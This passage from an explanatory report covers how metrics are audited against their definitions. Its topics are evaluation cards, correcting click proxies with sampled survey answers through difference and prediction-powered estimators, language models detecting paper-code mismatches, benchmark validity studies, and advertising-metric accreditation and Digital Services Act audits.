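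Cards also need maintenance. Hugging Face now recommends a newer library, LightEval, for evaluating language models, and describes it as more actively maintained than Evaluate. People who still use Evaluate may therefore be relying on cards that nobody is checking.

There is less evidence about whether these documents change anyone's decisions. Policy specialists interviewed for *Evaluation Cards* liked having the information in one place, and one said it saved a great deal of time. The researchers plan a systematic test of how people use the cards. Neither *Evaluation Cards* nor the work on Workflow Cards measured whether readers notice more faulty numbers when they have a card.

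## Audits that compare a metric with its definition

Cards and provenance records help only if somebody compares them with the program. An audit is such a comparison, made by someone other than the metric's author or through a separate procedure. For the video service's welcome rate, an auditor could work through five steps:

| Step | What the auditor does | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| List the components | Writes down "recommended videos" and "videos the user was glad to get" | A term with no clear meaning, such as "glad" |
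| Trace each component to its data field | Finds the log of recommendations for one and clicks for the other | An undisclosed proxy, or a count of the wrong group |
| Recompute the number with separate code | Writes a new query from the definition and runs it on the same data | A bug, or a choice that the definition leaves open |
| Run cases with known answers | Feeds the program a few invented users | Errors that are hard to see in large totals |
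| Compare the proxy with a direct measure | Asks a random sample of users whether they were glad | The size of the proxy's error |

Testing the code on a simple case with a known answer would have revealed Facebook's error in average viewing time. If one test viewer watches for one second and another for nine, the average as defined is five seconds. The faulty code would have divided the total of ten seconds by the one viewer who passed the three-second mark and returned ten.

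An auditor who recomputes a metric from its written definition, without reading the original program, is less likely to copy that program's mistakes. If the two results differ, the cause may be a gap in the definition rather than an error in either program. For example, if the definition sets no time limit for matching clicks to recommendations, the auditor might allow one hour where the original query allows 24. Matching results can both be wrong if the two programs read the same log and it is incomplete, as YouTube's was when ad-blocking software stopped it from recording some views.

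A service could pass every audit step except the comparison with a direct measure just by renaming its metric "click rate". METR made that comparison for SWE-bench by having maintainers review patches that the tests had already graded.

### Correcting the click count with a sample

Clicks give the video service's System A a welcome rate of 30%. Suppose the auditor picks 400 of its recommendations at random and asks the users who received them whether they were glad:

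| | Clicked | Did not click |
|---|---|---|
| Glad | 36 | 12 |
| Not glad | 84 | 268 |

A "yes" and a click each count as 1, and a "no" and the absence of a click each count as 0. The answer minus the click is then 1 for 12 recommendations, −1 for 84 and 0 for the rest, so the average difference is (12 − 84)/400, or −0.18. Adding this to the click rate gives a corrected estimate of 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12, or 12%, which is System A's true rate.

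Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. Survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator. If *f* is the proxy and *Y* the direct measure,

estimate = (average of *f* over all items) + (average of *Y* − *f* over the sample).

The expected value is E[*f*] + E[*Y*] − E[*f*], which is E[*Y*]. The clicks' errors cancel out, however large they are, provided the sample represents all the recommendations. For a 95% confidence interval, the margin is

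1.96 × √(Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*),

where *n* is the size of the sample and *N* the number of other items. In the example, Var(*Y* − *f*) is 96/400 − 0.18², or about 0.208. With a million recommendations in the log, the second term is negligible and the margin is about 4.5 percentage points.

The earlier correction for an imperfect test also gives 12% here, using *t* = 36/48 and *f* = 84/352 from the same sample. However, it divides by *t* − *f*, so it becomes unstable when the proxy is poor. The difference estimator avoids that division and also works for measures such as star ratings.

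But a poor proxy can still make the estimate less precise. The 400 answers alone would give 12% with a margin of only 3.2 points, so adding a million clicks has widened the margin. For System B, whose clicks are better evidence of gladness, the correction reduces the margin slightly, from 3.6 points to 3.4. *PPI++* (2023) fixes the loss of precision by multiplying the proxy by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. At λ = 0 the clicks have no effect, and at λ = 1 the formula is the plain correction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, so an analyst can choose whichever gives the smallest margin. For System A that weight is about 0.26, which reduces the margin to 3.0 points, about the same as adding 60 answers would.

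Even with the best weights, 400 answers for each system give a margin of error of about 4.1 points on the difference between the systems, slightly more than System B's true lead of four points. Finding out which system is better therefore takes a larger sample than checking whether 30% is badly wrong.

The method fails if the people who answer differ from those who don't. If glad users were twice as likely to respond, the corrected estimate for System A would be about 16.6%, and collecting more answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The risk is serious where few people respond, as on Kuaishou. The sample also has to come from the same period and users as the log. If tempting thumbnails become more common, last month's correction of 18 points will be too small.

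The proxy also must not depend on the sample, so an engineer can't use the 400 answers to choose a better matching window and then reuse them to correct the result. The margin assumes independent answers, which is doubtful if one user supplies 20 of them. The corrected welcome rate will also include any errors in users' answers, such as when people say they are glad about videos they later regret.

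### Mismatches between papers and code

Comparing a definition with a large program takes expert time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 635 cases in which a scientific paper and its code disagree. The 92 real cases come from 72 papers and were reported on GitHub or in published attempts to reproduce the research. GPT-5 created the other 543 by altering the code of 204 projects. In one real case, the paper describes scaling and shifting a network's values by two learned quantities, but the code first restricts both quantities to between 0 and 1.

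The researchers gave each paper and its code to 22 models and asked them to list the mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7%). GPT-5 found 70.0% of the artificial mismatches, though it may have had an advantage with changes it had made itself.

Models were best at noticing when the code lacked a step that the paper described, and worst at noticing when the code contained an important step that the paper left out. A model can find the first kind of discrepancy by checking the code for each step in the paper, but to find the second, it has to pick out one significant omission among the many details that a paper can reasonably skip. This weakness matters for metrics because undisclosed filters and matching windows are omissions of the second kind.

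Baumgärtner and Gurevych also checked 224 mismatches that the models reported in 20 papers but that were not on their original list. They confirmed 94.1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.7% from GPT-5 and 67.0% from the smaller GPT-OSS 20B. After they added the significant ones, the list had 129 mismatches, and each model had found between 41% and 56% of them. An auditor can therefore use a model's report as a list of places to look, but an empty report is weak evidence that the code matches its description.

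The best current models are newer than any in the study and may find more mismatches. But the test may have been easier than a real audit. The researchers kept a mismatch only if Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 could both confirm it when told where to look, or if a person confirmed it after the two disagreed. This reduced 124 candidates to 92 and may have removed some of the hardest ones. Models also did worse on recent papers, which they were less likely to have seen in training, and they would not have seen a company's private metric in training either.

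### Benchmarks and the concepts they name

Code that matches a metric's definition can still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how developers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They searched 46,114 conference papers for new benchmarks, and 29 experts assessed the 445 that qualified.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
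|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with another benchmark of a similar concept | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned concepts whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some benchmarks reused convenient material that was unsuitable for their purpose. For example, AIME is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers.

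The review relied on what the papers reported, so it would have missed a benchmark whose code contradicted a good description. The assessments also required judgment. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses test results instead, drawing on two ideas from social science. Convergent validity means that measures of the same concept agree, so two reasoning benchmarks should rank models similarly. Discriminant validity means that measures of different concepts agree less, so a reasoning benchmark and a bias benchmark should produce less similar rankings.

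The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claimed to measure. They excluded four on which the models' scores were too close together and four on which answer formats had distorted the rankings. An implementation problem like this can look like a lack of validity. On the four benchmarks with format problems, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.25 with those from Stanford's HELM program, compared with 0.74 on the ten other benchmarks they could compare.

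Reasoning benchmarks correlated with each other, but they correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks, so the scores give little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. Benchmarks of bias, refusal and unsafe-content detection often had correlations near or below zero with others in their own group. The distinction between refusal and over-refusal worked as intended, since models that did well on refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests that penalize refusing harmless ones.

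A benchmark's scoring format also affected the rankings. In one analysis, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings between benchmarks about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did. A benchmark's results for gender bias were closer to its own results for racial bias than to another benchmark's results for gender bias.

The ranking of models by accuracy on the bias test BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in announcements of new commercial models, so a company could report progress on bias when its model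 has mainly become better at reasoning.

General ability complicates this result because larger models do better on most tests. Kearns found that standard statistical methods for separating capabilities in benchmark scores often recover little more than model size. Desai and colleagues didn't remove this shared influence from their comparison. They also warn that weak agreement among bias benchmarks may mean that "bias" covers several distinct things and that each benchmark could validly measure one of them. Rankings can help identify which benchmarks need a closer look, but someone still has to read the questions, as these researchers did for BBQ.

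### Faults in the audits themselves

Another way to test a benchmark is to edit its questions. A change of wording should leave the score alone, while a change to what the question is about should affect it in a predictable way. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, applied this method to five safety benchmarks and two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with 200 questions from each benchmark. Their own program went wrong in five ways:

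| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Edits with no effect | A change to the answer labels in TruthfulQA and BBQ never reached the model |
| Unreadable answers | On TruthfulQA, the program could read only 44% of Qwen's answers and counted the rest as wrong |
| Scoring against the benchmark's rules | On CrowS-Pairs, it counted the stereotyped sentence as correct, so Mistral's strong preference for stereotypes looked like 99% fairness |
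| Unpaired error margins | It resampled original and edited questions separately, although each edited question belongs with its original |
| One ratio for two kinds of test | It rewarded large changes in answers even on BBQ, where a fair model's answers should stay the same |

The ratio divides the effect of meaningful edits by the effect of superficial ones, so a high value is supposed to be good. To avoid dividing by zero, the program uses a divisor of at least 0.01. While repairing the ineffective edits, Li and colleagues introduced another fault on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic text. The program searched for two answer words among the 50 that the model ranked as most likely, usually found neither, and defaulted to the same answer. Superficial edits then had no effect, and meaningful edits changed the score by 0.2 only because they changed which answer was correct. The resulting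 ratio was 0.2/0.01, or 20, which was higher than the ratios of 13.0 and 8.3 for the two TruthfulQA results that passed all the numerical checks. The researchers found the fault only by inspecting the model's probabilities for individual answers.

Li and colleagues drew up six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. Of their ten combinations of model and benchmark, three were unsuitable for the method, three used scoring that nobody had validated, two failed numerical checks and two were exploratory. None could have counted as confirmed, because the researchers had not yet fully implemented all six checks. The result is therefore not evidence against the five benchmarks, and the study is too small to show how common these faults are elsewhere. The study does support the researchers' recommendation that auditors publish a log of every error they find, including the wrong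 number it produced and how much the correction changed that number.

### Accreditation of advertising metrics

The Media Rating Council (MRC), an American industry body, has long overseen audits of the numbers that media companies and measurement firms give advertisers. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2012) describes MRC accreditation as "completely voluntary". According to PPC Land's *Media Rating Council*, about 110 products across online advertising, television, radio and other media had accreditation in mid-2026.

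Independent accountants carry out the audits every year. The Media Rating Council's *Audit and Accreditation Process* lists what they examine, including how a service collects and processes data, how accurately it measures audiences, how it filters out invalid traffic and what it discloses about its methods. The council's *Engagement of Independent CPAs* (2008) explains that the accountants' findings go to its board, which makes the final decision. A major change in method triggers a new review, which could catch an error introduced after a metric's launch.

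The audited company pays for the audit, which PPC Land reports can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The company must give the Media Rating Council (MRC) complete information, but the detailed report is confidential to the company, the accountants and MRC members. The MRC's *MRC Pre-Audit Policy* (2023) allows the company, in some cases, to withhold the findings of a preliminary audit from members too. Customers get the MRC's public standards and the company's required disclosures, which include known errors and adjustments to the data.

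Accreditation also covers less than advertisers might assume from the logo. Google's *Media Rating Council (MRC) accredited metrics* (2025) explains that the MRC accredits individual metrics, and only in certain environments and ad formats. In an email included in Adalytics' *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*, an MRC official wrote that the accreditation for TrueView, Google's skippable video ads, applied only to ads shown within a video stream and only to the numbers in one report. An advertiser who sees the logo beside one metric can't assume that anyone has checked the others on the same dashboard.

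### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit each year (Google, 2025). The auditors check whether a company obeys the law, not whether its metrics are accurate. But the law requires platforms to describe how their recommender systems work, so auditors have to compare a written description with a program.

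Auditors have broad powers to compare a metric with its definition. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) notes that platforms must give auditors access to all relevant data, including data about algorithms. The company may remove sensitive information from the public version of the audit report.

Many auditors used these powers cautiously in the first round of audits, which 19 companies published in late 2024. EY's audit of Facebook mostly repeated the law's wording as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. EY had agreed in its contract not to give opinions on legal interpretation. EY also reached no conclusion on several obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, including those on systemic risks. Holznagel found no legal basis for leaving these obligations out.

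*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which must all let users change how their recommender systems select content. EY reported that it had compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a change of settings and found an effect, but it didn't say how large. For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG wrote that it couldn't determine whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the system. TikTok received a negative conclusion. The other platforms received positive ones, although their auditors had faced similar difficulties and acknowledged them less openly.

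The researchers saw only the public reports, so the confidential parts may describe better tests. They suggest having simulated users operate a platform and recording what it recommends. An earlier study they cite found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would not have noticed that they were false.

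Companies choose and pay their auditors. The consulting firm FTI wrote a comparatively critical first report on X, with negative opinions even in areas under investigation. X then hired a different auditor for the second round, while the other companies kept theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). An auditor might therefore worry that criticizing a client will mean losing it, though X may have changed firms for other reasons. Across all platforms, negative opinions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second (KPMG, 2026). The percentages alone don't show whether the platforms improved or the auditors became more lenient.

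EY's second-round audit of the app store Google Play, published by Google (2025), shows how detailed such checks can be. EY inspected the store's code to confirm that it labels advertisements "Sponsored", and compared the code for choosing an ad's audience with the options that advertisers see. Its check of the recommender system's "main parameters" was weaker. Google defined these as the criteria "most significant" in choosing what to suggest, which largely repeats the law. EY reviewed a list that Google's staff had approved and found no sign of other parameters. Its threshold for a serious failure was also fairly generous. A control, such as an automated check, had to work for at least 95% of the year, so one that failed for 18 days could still pass that part of the test. EY gave no opinion on the design or operation of the algorithms as a whole.

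In the first round, EY also inspected YouTube's recommender code and reported that the main parameters matched those on YouTube's public information page. This resembles testing a metric's code against its definition, but the page describes how YouTube ranks videos, not how it calculates a reported number. EY's report doesn't explain how EY made the comparison. MRC auditors examine the processing behind reported numbers, so they may well test metrics against their definitions, but outsiders can't check because the audit reports are confidential. The clearest public tests of metric code come from researchers, such as Grusky's comparison of 17 ROUGE packages with the original program. Grusky didn't need anyone's permission to run that test because the packages were public.
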